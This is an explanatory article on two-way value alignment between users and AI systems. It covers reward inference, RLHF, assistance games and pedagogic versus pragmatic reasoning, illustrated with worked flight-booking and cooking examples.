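# Two-way value alignment between humans and machines

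## What does it mean for a person and a machine to align with each other?

Value alignment is the problem of getting a machine to pursue what the people it serves actually want. Much of the work on it is one-way: people supply judgements or examples, and engineers fit the machine to them. In two-way, or bidirectional, value alignment, the machine infers what a user wants while they act together, and the user works out what the machine has learned so far and adjusts to it.

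Suppose an assistant books trips for a user who cares about both travel time and price, but much more about time. With weights that add up to 1, the user's weight on time is v = 0.8 and the weight on price is 0.2. The assistant has not been told v. It has inferred a weight on time of x = 0.4 from a few earlier bookings, which would suit a somewhat thrifty traveller.

Suppose the assistant must choose between two flights, each scored from 0 to 1 for speed and for cheapness. The direct flight scores 0.9 for speed and 0.3 for cheapness, and the connecting flight scores 0.3 and 0.9. The user's weights give the direct flight a value of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 and the connecting flight 0.42. The assistant's weights reverse the order, giving the direct flight 0.54 and the connecting flight 0.66. The assistant therefore books the connecting flight, although the user would gladly have paid more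 to avoid the layover.

A rule like this, which scores outcomes by how much the user wants them, is called a reward function. The machine's estimate is the reward function that the assistant currently attributes to the user (here, x = 0.4). The user also has some idea of what the assistant thinks they want, which we call the user's picture of the machine. In this picture, y is the weight on time that the user thinks the assistant is using.

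Researchers have built something close to this toy example. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) describes a flight-booking game in which the user has a reward function with eight weights over the features of a flight. The user describes the flight they want in their own words, and the assistant must then either guess the user's favourite from a new set of three flights or ask for another description.

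### Two gaps

For the pair to align, two distances have to shrink. One is the value gap, between what the user wants and what the machine estimates, which is 0.4 in the example. The other is the picture gap, between the machine's estimate and what the user believes that estimate to be. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, define the process in just this way, as the shrinking of both distances until everything converges on the user's true values. (They call the reward function a "value function".)

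Closing one gap does not necessarily close the other. The table keeps v at 0.8 and varies the rest.

| Machine's estimate (x) | User's picture (y) | Value gap | Picture gap | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | The user hands over the booking with confidence and gets the slow trip. |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | The user expects the slow trip and can step in. |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | The assistant would book the right trip, but the user does not trust it to. |
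| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | The user can hand over the booking, and has good reason to. |

The top row is the misleading case, because the user's picture agrees perfectly with the user's own values and so nothing looks wrong. A picture is accurate if it agrees with the machine's estimate, even when that estimate is mistaken.

The machine's estimate alone determines which flight it books, but the user's picture of that estimate also matters, because the user relies on it to judge when to leave the assistant alone and when to correct it. Suppose the assistant's estimate has reached 0.8 while the user still believes it is 0.4. The user, trying to help, says that money is no object. An assistant that takes the remark literally will move its estimate towards 1, and the value gap will open again.

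In practice, too, one gap can narrow without the other. In the Scout Exploration Game, where a person directs three robot scouts, Yuan and colleagues found that detailed explanations gave players a more accurate picture of the scouts' estimate than brief ones did, but didn't make the estimate noticeably better.

### What may change on the user's side

For present purposes, the machine can adjust only its estimate. A user may change their picture of the machine, their behaviour towards it, or their values.

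Say the assistant proposes the connecting flight and adds that it chose the option for its low fare. The user, who had assumed y = 0.8, revises that to about 0.4, which is a change of picture. The user then changes their behaviour by turning down connections at once and giving reasons, where previously they would have accepted. In both cases v stays at 0.8. Both changes help the process, because with an accurate picture the user knows which corrections the machine needs, and with informative behaviour the user supplies them.

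A user's values can change during the interaction. If the user grows used to low fares after half a dozen cheap connections and now puts a weight of only 0.6 on travel time, the value gap halves, from 0.4 to 0.2, even though the assistant has learned nothing. The size of the gap alone cannot distinguish this case from one in which the assistant improved its estimate to 0.6 while the user's values stayed the same. Behaviour is not a reliable guide either, because a user who stops complaining about connections may have come to like them or may have given up. Whether a machine should get credit for a gap that narrowed because the user changed depends on what it ought to aim at when values change, which is a harder question than how to measure the gap.

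In an intermediate case, the user discovers a preference during the conversation. *ACCORD* (2026), a test of assistants on shopping and travel booking, separates preferences that the user holds but has not mentioned from preferences that form only when the assistant brings up a relevant fact. For instance, a traveller may realise that they want checked luggage only when they see a fare that includes it. The strongest of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 0.88 out of 1 on unmentioned firm requirements in the travel tasks and 0.65 on preferences triggered by a new fact. It satisfied every preference in 21% of those tasks. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do, though the distinction between the two kinds of preference is more durable.

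It is not clear, however, that such a preference is a change in values. The traveller who wants the luggage included may have learned a fact about fares while still caring about the same things. The users in *ACCORD* are also simulated by a language model, whose instructions already contain the "new" preference and a rule about when to reveal it. The benchmark therefore measures whether an assistant raises the right facts, and it cannot show that anyone's values changed. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that preferences emerge through interaction and that human and model behaviour evolve together. On this view, a figure such as v = 0.8 would at best describe a person's preferences at one moment.

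### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

The assistant could get from 0.4 to 0.8 by observing the person's choices, which carry information about weights that few people could state themselves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well by it, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) traces the idea to Kalman's 1964 work on recovering the objective behind optimal control. Within AI, Stuart Russell is usually credited with posing the problem, in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998).

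Inferring a reward function from behaviour is difficult because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) begins by characterising the set of reward functions for which a given way of acting is optimal. In the trip example, if w is the unknown weight on time, the direct flight is worth 0.3 + 0.6w and the connection 0.9 − 0.6w, so the direct flight is better whenever w is above 0.5. If a user who never makes mistakes picks the direct flight, that rules out the assistant's weight of 0.4. But 0.55 and 0.95 both remain possible, and the assistant needs further choices between other flights to narrow the range.

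Real users do make mistakes. They click on the wrong line, or book late at night, and if the assistant treated every choice as flawless then one slip could exclude the truth for good. The usual remedy is to assume noisily rational choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, though not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the probability that a person picks option c as

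P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of the option and the sum in the denominator runs over all the options c′ that the person could have picked. The number β stands for how consistently the person chooses well. At β = 0 they choose at random and their choices reveal nothing. As β grows without limit they always take the best option, and the formula turns back into the strict rule of the previous paragraphs.

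With two options, only the difference in reward matters. If β = 5, the formula gives a probability of about 86% that a user with weight 0.8 picks the direct flight, which is better for them by 0.36. For a user with weight 0.4, the direct flight is worse by 0.12, and the probability is about 35%. For simplicity, assume the assistant considers only these two weights and initially assigns a probability of 75% to 0.4 and 25% to 0.8. If the user picks the direct flight, a choice about 2.4 times as likely from a user with weight 0.8, then by Bayes' rule the odds in favour of 0.8 rise by that factor, and its probability goes from 25% to about 45%. A second such choice raises it to about 66%, which makes the correct weight the more probable one.

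The machine also has to guess β, and much depends on it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* concludes from theory and experiments that overestimating β is particularly harmful. To see why in the example, suppose the user slips once and picks the connection. With β = 5, the slip shifts the odds against the true weight by a factor of about 4.6, which two or three ordinary choices will offset. If the assistant assumes β = 20, the factor is more than 1,200.

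The formula covers more than explicit choices between flights. As Jeon and colleagues point out, a person who switches a robot off has chosen that over letting it carry on, which reveals something about what they want. By the same reasoning, a user who cancels a booking has implicitly compared cancelling with keeping it. Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula from the modest assumption that people's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best option. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the formula as the standard model for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training of language models on people's comparisons of outputs, and criticises the habit of keeping β fixed.

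But this model has known weaknesses. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that it makes the relative odds of two options independent of what else is on offer, and that marketing researchers widely use a different model, in which people always choose the option they value most, but their values fluctuate at random. Assuming this independence simplifies calculation, but the assumption is sometimes plainly false of people. If the airline adds a second connecting flight almost identical to the existing one, the formula lowers the probability of choosing the direct flight from 86% to 75%, although hardly any traveller would choose differently.

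For two-way alignment a further assumption matters more. The user in these calculations chooses as if nobody were learning from the choice.

### From Wiener's warning to a two-way process

Concern about both gaps is older than inverse reinforcement learning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) wrote that people who start a machine they cannot stop in time had better be sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it." Alignment researchers constantly quote this warning about the value gap, but they often replace the middle with an ellipsis, as Yuan and colleagues do. The omitted words concern the operator. Wiener wrote that people could not interfere because the machine's action would be so fast and irrevocable that they would lack the data to intervene.

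He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles may be unable to stand because they get no information about the position of their own body. He thought people might likewise be fully able to turn a machine off but not know until too late that they should. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory sets it to maximum output and, having what would now be called a wrong mental model of the machine, goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

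For a long time, later research treated these problems separately. Inverse reinforcement learning moves x towards v but does not address y. Explainable AI, the field that tries to make a system's decisions intelligible to people, mostly improves the user's picture of a machine whose decision-making stays fixed. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took a step towards joining the two sides by treating person and machine as partners in one game. Both are scored by the person's reward function, but only the person knows it at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a person who simply acts as they would alone does not, in general, play this game optimally, since acting in a way that teaches the machine can earn more reward. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, then modelled a person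 who considers what the robot will learn from their choices, and a robot that interprets those choices accordingly. In 2022, Yuan and colleagues added a machine that also explains its current estimate, so that the user can see what needs correcting, and called the approach bidirectional value alignment.

The phrase has since gained a second, much wider sense. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) pairs the alignment of AI to humans with "aligning humans to AI", meaning helping individuals and societies to understand, criticise and adapt to the technology, including people who never use it. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen and Pataranutaporn, 2025) likewise describes a process in which humans and AI "co-adapt". This wider sense lacks a fixed standard for success. In the narrower sense, where for example a booking assistant and its user come to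 understand each other, the user's own values set that standard.

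## How does learning inside the interaction differ from learning preferences once?

Most chat assistants are trained partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers work out what people want before users interact with the assistant. RLHF is the best-known form of one-shot preference learning, where developers collect judgements, fit a reward function to them, freeze it and then train the system to maximise it.

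### Compare, fit, freeze, optimise

The process starts with comparisons. A language model produces two outputs for an input x, such as a question, and a rater picks the better one. Developers gather many such choices from many raters.

They then train a second network, the reward model, to give each output a score r̂(x, y). They usually assume noisily rational choice with β = 1 and adjust the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. An output that scores one point higher than another then has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance.

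At this stage the developers freeze the reward model and train the language model to score well on it. As Chen and colleagues write the objective, they look for the policy π (a rule for turning inputs into outputs) that achieves

max over π of E[ r̂(x, y) ]

where x comes from a collection of inputs and y from the policy. In practice developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, since hard optimisation tends to turn up outputs that the reward model overrates.

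Chen and colleagues criticise three assumptions behind this formula. The first is that values stay fixed, because r̂ does not change while the model trains on it. The second is that each output can be judged alone. In a chat, x may include the earlier conversation, but the score does not depend on what the user does afterwards, such as spending an hour on a plan built on a misunderstanding. The third is that the person only supplies labels. A rater doesn't look at what the model has learned so far and choose the next comparison to correct it. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* similarly objects that people often have to supply rewards and demonstrations before training begins, when they are least sure what information would help the machine.

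### The assistance game

In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed, now usually called an assistance game, a player takes the rater's place. The formal definition has these parts:

- a set S of states of the world;
- a set of actions for the human and a set of actions for the robot;
- a rule giving the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, of which one, θ, is the true one;
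- a reward function R(s, h, a; θ) that both players share, where s is the state, h the human's action and a the robot's action;
- a probability distribution over the initial state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

At the start, the human sees θ and the robot does not. At each step t, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The best pair of policies maximises the expected sum of γᵗ R(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ; θ).

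A robot can share a person's reward function without acquiring the person's appetites. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person wants coffee in the morning, and the robot should want the person to get coffee but should not want any itself. The definition includes no separate bonus for teaching or learning. The human has a reason to teach, and the robot has a reason to learn, because a better-informed robot earns more of the reward they share.

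### Why this is a planning problem

Suppose the robot knows how a person would behave under each possible θ. It can then treat θ as a hidden part of the world and the person's actions as evidence about it. Researchers call a problem where a single planner acts without seeing the whole state a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The robot keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to each θ, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each of the person's actions, as the trip assistant did after each choice of flight. Unlike the trip assistant, the robot also considers, when choosing an action, what it is likely to observe later and how that would change b.

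In the full game, though, the person's behaviour isn't fixed in advance, because the person chooses it while considering what the robot will infer. Joint planning by players with different private information is, in general, drastically harder than solving a POMDP. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoided this difficulty by introducing an imaginary coordinator, who sees everything that both players see but does not see θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. The human then takes the action assigned to their own θ. Since θ is the only private information in the game, the coordinator faces a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states. For every pair of policies in the game, there is a coordinator policy that earns the same reward. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's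 belief.

The coordinator's problem is still hard because the number of possible rules to consider at each step grows exponentially with the number of values θ can take. If the human has three actions and θ can take ten values, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by using the fact that the human has full information. Even so, most later work used about ten reward parameters or fewer, until *AssistanceZero* (2025) addressed a building task with roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

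The best pair of policies shows how well the two players could do if a coordinator had them agree on a code before the human learned θ. No such coordinator exists, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program the human to follow the code. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied whether the two could instead reach a good code through repeated play. They give efficient learning rules that, over many rounds, secure at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely doubted conjecture in complexity theory is true. The human must also follow one of these learning rules, so the guarantee may not hold for a person who improvises.

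### Why a person who acts as if alone teaches badly

In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine usually learns by watching a person who does the task well and ignores the machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small game about office supplies to show why that person is a poor teacher.

The human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

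Because the robot gets no more information and the reward is linear in θ, it should act as though θ equaled the mean of its belief. It makes 50 of each item if that mean is between 4/9 and 5/9, and otherwise 90 of whichever item it thinks is worth more.

A human with θ = 0.49 values staples very slightly more. Acting as if alone, this human makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects such behaviour concludes only that θ is below 0.5. The mean of its belief is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 to the human. The total is 46.92.

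If the human makes one of each instead, their own work is worth 1.00, a loss of 0.02. But a person acting alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. The robot therefore concludes that θ = 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which raises the total to 51.

The same comparison gives the exact value of θ at which teaching becomes worthwhile. Making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51, so a human who prefers staples should make one of each whenever θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, a human who prefers paperclips should make one of each whenever θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. If the robot learns that humans behave this way, its best replies stay the same, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

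When the robot assumes that the human acts as if alone, the human thus has a reason to act differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem shows only that such games exist, and the gain can be small. In the office-supplies game, acting as if alone earns an average of 69 over all values of θ, while teaching earns about 69.27. The difference is small because teaching changes the outcome only for people who are nearly indifferent.

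In a second, larger test, the robot had to learn which parts of a grid were rewarding from a single demonstrated path. The expert path went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that spot was. A path computed to be instructive also visited another area of high reward. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features, the instructive demonstrations led to better estimates of the rewards and better behaviour. The demonstrators were algorithms that knew how the robot would learn, which real users rarely do, so the test did not address how people teach in practice or how a machine should interpret their teaching.

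### What a machine gains by learning while it acts

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Rohin Shah and colleagues, 2020) compares two designs for a machine that learns what a person wants. In reward learning, one module works out what the person wants and another acts on that conclusion. In assistance, a single process does both, so the machine can make plans that depend on what it expects to learn later.

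In an interview with TalkRL, a podcast on reinforcement learning, Shah gave the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but all three pies need the same crust, so making the crust is useful and rules out none of them. An assisting robot makes the crust, asks Alice about the filling when she comes home, and finishes the pie. A robot that must finish learning before it acts either guesses the filling or does nothing until she returns.

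Combining learning with planning also determines which questions are worth asking. Shah imagines a household robot whose only task, for now, is to learn its owner's reward function. It asks what time they like dinner, what colour they would paint the house, and eventually where they would hide if aliens arrived from Mars, because each answer would tell it something about the reward function. A robot that was also planning its actions would skip the question about aliens, because the answer is unlikely to affect anything it does soon.

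Suppose the robot in the office-supplies game gets no demonstration but may ask for θ before it acts. Without asking, its best choice is 50 of each, worth 50. If it knows θ, it can choose the best option for that value, which is worth about 67.8 on average, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than 17.8. If the robot already knows that θ is above 0.6, the answer is worth nothing even though the robot is still uncertain about the exact value, because 90 paperclips is the best choice for every remaining value.

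Making 50 of each is also the cautious choice, since it is worth exactly 50 whatever θ is, while 90 paperclips could be worth anything from 0 to 90. But the robot chooses it only because it has the highest expected reward. If the mean of the robot's belief about θ rises even slightly above 5/9, the robot switches to 90 paperclips despite the risk. A designer who wants more caution has to change what the robot maximises, for example to the worst-case reward.

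The LessWrong essay *a sketch of helpfulness theory with equivocal principals* attributes both habits, asking only when a question becomes relevant and keeping options open, to removing the artificial boundary between training and deployment. Simulations in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) offer some experimental support for removing it. An assistant that advised a decision-maker did significantly better than one that first elicited a reward function and then automated the decisions. However, the decision-maker kept control, so it is hard to say how much of the advantage came from continued learning and how much from leaving the decision-maker in charge.

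These benefits are properties of an ideal planner. As Shah said in the interview, the paper covers whether the best solution to the mathematical problem is the behaviour people want, but not how to compute that solution.

### When the answer people prefer makes the work worse

In the assistance game, rewards depend on how both parties' actions unfold and the human may respond to the learner, so it drops two of the three assumptions behind RLHF. It keeps the third, that values are fixed. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' definition, the reward parameter θ is static, and the human knows it from the start.

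People may not know their preferences yet, and their preferences may change during the interaction. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) considers people who are still finding out what they like by trying the options. In its simulations, a robot with a correct model of how people learn was able to help them, but a robot that modeled them as noisily rational choosers who already knew their preferences could leave them worse off than no assistance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences change from round to round, but require the whole sequence to be fixed before play begins. They prove that if preferences can depend on earlier rounds, there are fundamental limits on learning to assist well.

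Chen and colleagues, writing in July 2026, propose an objective that allows for such dependence. They score the whole interaction τ, meaning the full sequence of situations and of actions by both parties:

max over π of E[ Σₜ r*(xₜ, hₜ, aₜ; τ₍<ₜ₎) ]

Here xₜ is the situation at step t, hₜ and aₜ are what the human and the AI do, and τ₍<ₜ₎ is everything before that step. Unlike in the RLHF objective, the reward depends on the human's action as well as the AI's and may also depend on the history, and the expectation is over whole interactions. Chen and colleagues also define complementarity, which holds at a given step if the human and AI together get more reward than either would alone.

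Their running example is a developer who works with a coding assistant. At first the developer accepts suggestions to save time. After some bad ones, the developer starts asking for explanations and checking results, then relaxes again as the assistant proves reliable. The reply the developer would rate highest at the moment may therefore be the wrong one to give. Suppose a complete function earns a rating of 0.8, while a question about how the code should handle missing data earns 0.6. If the developer pastes in the function without checking it and the next stage of the work is worth only 0.2 as a result, the total is 1.0. If the question leads to code that fits, and the next stage is worth 0.9, the total is 1.5. Training on the whole interaction therefore favours the question, even though training on single replies would favour the function.

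Chen and colleagues argue for a change of objective, based on a workshop with 70 participants, but they did not train a model on it. The difficult part is r*. A rater can compare two replies in a minute, but finding out whether a codebase stayed maintainable may take months, and it is then unclear which of several hundred replies deserves the credit.

### Is repeated retraining already a loop?

Developers usually train a model more than once. They collect ratings from users, fit a new reward model and release a new version, and users then react to that version. One could fairly object that this is already a slow two-way process.

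Repeated rounds of preference training can correct mistakes that a single round would leave in place. But they estimate the average values of the raters, while an assistance game estimates the values of the person the machine is helping. If half the raters like short answers and the other half like long ones, a reward model that knows nothing about the individual user will score the two about equally. More rounds of the same feedback will make that average more precise without showing which kind of answer the current user wants.

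The speed of updating matters too. Shah describes a robot that sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie and fetches the mixing bowl. A system that learns only between tasks could watch the whole pie being made but only help with the next one. When a product learns through retraining, a user's correction may improve a later version but comes too late to help with the current task.

Suppose developers made the loop very fast and fitted it to one person. Shah and colleagues call this interactive reward learning. The machine alternates between learning and acting, for example with ten steps of each. It still can't form the plan that worked for the pie, because the acting module chooses a filling based on the current estimate, without accounting for what the learning module will learn later.

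| Approach | Whose values | When the estimate changes | Plans around what the user will do or reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, trained once | Many raters, pooled | Not after the reward model is frozen | No |
| RLHF, retrained | Many raters and users, pooled | With each new version | No |
| Alternating learning and acting | This user | In each learning phase | No |
| Assistance game | This user | After each informative action | Yes |

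The table compares objectives, and a trained model may behave better than its objective implies. Shah distinguishes how developers train a system from what the system does when running, and points out that learning from human feedback can produce an assistant in the full sense. A language model trained with RLHF can already ask a question during a conversation and use the answer. If raters judged complete conversations, including how the work turned out, training would reward the model for asking good questions and for waiting when waiting helps.

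The objection is right that human ratings and two-way alignment are compatible, but retraining alone does not provide a model of how users respond. People learn which phrasings work with the current version and stop asking for things it does badly, and the next reward model is then fitted to their adapted behaviour. If developers treat those ratings as direct evidence of what users want, they may mistake users' workarounds for preferences.

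## How does a machine infer goals from a user who is trying to teach it?

A traveller who knows that the assistant is learning may pick a flight partly to teach it. They might take the fastest flight, even though a slightly slower one would have suited them about as well, to show more clearly that they care about time. An assistant that expects this can learn more from the choice than one that assumes the traveller simply picked the flight they liked best.

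People make this kind of inference constantly in conversation. If someone looks at three apples and says that some of them are red, listeners conclude that not all are, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all". *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed that models of such remarks and models of people teaching robots are versions of the same calculation, in which each side adjusts to what the other would choose or conclude.

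### Four steps of reasoning

Let θ stand for what the user wants, such as a particular weight on travel time, and let b(θ) be the probability that the machine gives to θ before the user chooses. The reasoning starts with a literal user, who picks what is best in itself and follows the formula for noisily rational choice from the first section:

P₀(c | θ) ∝ exp(β · r(c; θ))

Here ∝ means "proportional to", which saves writing out the denominator. A literal machine assumes such a user and applies Bayes' rule:

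b₀(θ | c) ∝ P₀(c | θ) · b(θ)

A pedagogic user works out what the literal machine would conclude from each option and favours the options that would lead it to the truth. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a study first presented in 2016, write this as

P₁(c | θ) ∝ b₀(θ | c)^α

The exponent α controls how strongly the user favours instructive options. At α = 0 they choose at random, and as α grows they settle on the most instructive option. Ho and colleagues illustrate instructive choice with the example of teaching someone the concept of even numbers. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are equally likely as random draws, but a learner who sees only twos will probably think the concept is "the number 2".

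Finally, a pragmatic machine assumes that the user is pedagogic and applies Bayes' rule to that behaviour instead:

b₁(θ | c) ∝ P₁(c | θ) · b(θ)

The chain could continue with a user who anticipates the pragmatic machine, and so on. The statement "two of the apples are red" is also literally true when three are red. In a simulation of such statements by Wang and colleagues, the listener's average probability of recovering the right number was 0.5 after one round of reasoning and 1 when the reasoning continued until further rounds changed nothing.

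### A worked example

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the assistant considers it equally likely that the user cares strongly or mildly about time. A literal user picks the fastest trip with probability 0.6 if they care strongly and 0.3 if they care mildly.

| | Fastest trip | Another trip |
|---|---|---|
| Literal user who cares strongly | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Literal user who cares mildly | 0.30 | 0.70 |
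| Literal machine's belief in "strongly" | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Pedagogic user who cares strongly (α = 2) | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Pedagogic user who cares mildly (α = 2) | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Pragmatic machine's belief in "strongly" | 0.78 | 0.23 |

When a literal machine sees a user pick the fastest trip, its belief in "strongly" is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.67. A pedagogic user who cares strongly compares this with the 0.36 that another trip would produce. With α = 2, they choose in proportion to the squares of these beliefs, 0.44 and 0.13, so they pick the fastest trip 77% of the time. A pedagogic user who cares mildly does the same calculation for "mildly" and picks it only 22% of the time. The two kinds of user now differ more in how often they pick the fastest trip, so that pick gives a pragmatic machine stronger evidence, and its belief in "strongly" reaches 0.78.

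But if the user was literal, 0.78 is overconfident. Out of 100 literal users who pick the fastest trip, about 67 care strongly, while the pragmatic machine predicts 78. The overconfidence compounds if the machine treats later picks the same way. After three picks of the fastest trip, its estimate is 0.98 when it should be 0.89. A literal machine with a pedagogic user is underconfident instead and learns too slowly.

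The size of the effect depends on α, which the machine also has to guess. At α = 1 the pragmatic machine's belief would be 0.65, slightly below the literal machine's, and at α = 10 it would be 0.998.

### Do people choose what teaches best?

There is some evidence that people choose more informative actions when they are teaching. Ho and colleagues asked 60 people recruited online to move through a grid with three possible goals. They paid one group for reaching the right goal and the other for how well a partner did after seeing their moves. Those teaching a partner took the more informative route in an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those just doing the task.

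In a second experiment, each tile colour was either safe or carried a points penalty. People who were teaching went out of their way to cross several safe colours, and some went back and forth between them, which doesn't help anyone who only wants to reach the goal. A standard algorithm learned the tile values better from these demonstrations, even though it assumed the user wasn't teaching.

In *Show or Tell?* (2020), however, most people who taught by demonstration simply played for the highest score. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of people playing alone, and their less successful rounds showed no clear teaching strategy, such as collecting a single object to indicate its value.

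The strongest recent evidence comes from a task with the roles reversed. *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 60 people acted as designers who knew which key opened which door. They placed identical-looking keys on trays to help a user who did not know. A pragmatic model, in which designers weigh convenience against informativeness, matched their placements closely (a correlation of 0.95), while a model based on convenience alone did poorly (0.32). The pragmatic model's advantage here may be somewhat inflated, because Ying and colleagues fitted each model's settings to the data and the pragmatic model had more of them. For the 50 users who had to interpret the placements, a simple rule about which door was nearest did almost as well as the pragmatic model (0.91 against 0.95).

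### Teaching while getting the task done

In Ho and colleagues' formula, the user cares only about what the machine will believe. A real traveller also has to take the flight. Fisac and colleagues therefore put the reasoning inside an assistance game, where teaching is worthwhile only if it raises the shared reward. In their model the user picks action h with probability

P(h | θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, h, a; θ))

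where s is the state of the world, b the robot's current belief and a the robot's action, which the user sees first. Q is the total reward the pair can expect from then on. The robot then updates its belief to b′(θ) ∝ P(h | θ) · b(θ).

The user's behaviour depends on Q, which depends on how the robot will act later, which depends on how the robot interprets the user's behaviour. Fisac and colleagues resolve this circularity by working backwards from the end of the task. At each step they look for a way of acting and a way of interpreting that fit each other, which they call a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium.

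In one scenario from a simulated cooking test of this idea, the user wants soup, but the robot believes they want salad. The user waits for a turn instead of adding spinach. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup. A literal robot sees the same actions but doesn't infer that the user wants soup.

With four possible recipes and β = 5, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair made the right meal 97% of the time. A literal robot working with a user who ignored what the robot was learning did so 46% of the time. At β = 1, where the user's choices are much noisier, the figures were 29% and 24%, so there was little to gain from teaching. Both the user and the robot differed between the pairs, so these comparisons can't show how much each contributed. The simulated users also behaved exactly as the robot's model assumed.

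To teach well, the user has to know what the robot currently believes. Fisac and colleagues make the strong assumption that people can work this out from the robot's behaviour, and they treat any mistakes as random noise in the user's choices. A systematic mistake is worse than noise, because a user who wrongly thinks that the assistant already understands how much they value time will see no reason to teach it.

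#### Waiting as a signal

Malik and colleagues found similar behaviour in a larger cooking task. The user wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or tomato soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), and the robot starts by preparing meat. A literal user who wants a sandwich might prepare bread next, but the soup also needs bread, so the robot still couldn't tell which dish the user wants. In the optimal solution, the user prepares tomatoes if they want soup and does nothing if they want a sandwich. Waiting would waste a turn if the user were working alone, but here it signals a sandwich because the robot knows that a user who wanted soup would have started on the tomatoes.

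In these experiments the optimal pair always made the right meal, while the literal approach failed up to half the time. Malik and colleagues could study such cases because their new method avoids searching through every rule the user might follow. It computes what the user would do for each recipe, given the robot's plan for responding to each user action. With three recipes and two ingredients, the method cut the time to find the exact solution from 395 seconds to about 0.1.

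Larger problems required approximate planning. With four recipes, four ingredients and a fixed budget of 30,000 simulated runs, the new method achieved an average value of 0.631, where 1 is the reward for making the right meal. A standard planner called POMCP achieved 0.429, and a version designed for teams, FV-POMCP, achieved 0.511. All three were applied to the same game, so these values measure how well each method plans, not whether teaching helps.

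#### More than one code can work

There can be more than one equilibrium. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person asks a robot for a red or a blue object by pressing a red or a blue button. Matching the colours seems natural, but the reverse code works just as well if both sides use it. If the robot fetches the blue object whenever the person presses red, a person who wants the blue object should press red.

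The equations therefore do not determine what a signal means. Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to converge on whichever convention stands out, and they expect robots will need to account for this. Otherwise, a machine could compute an equilibrium correctly and still misread a user who had a different one in mind.

### Which mistake about the user is worse?

A machine usually does not know whether its user is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which assumption is safer, and proved that the four possible pairs always rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties allowed:

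1. pragmatic machine, pedagogic user
2. literal machine, pedagogic user
3. literal machine, literal user
4. pragmatic machine, literal user

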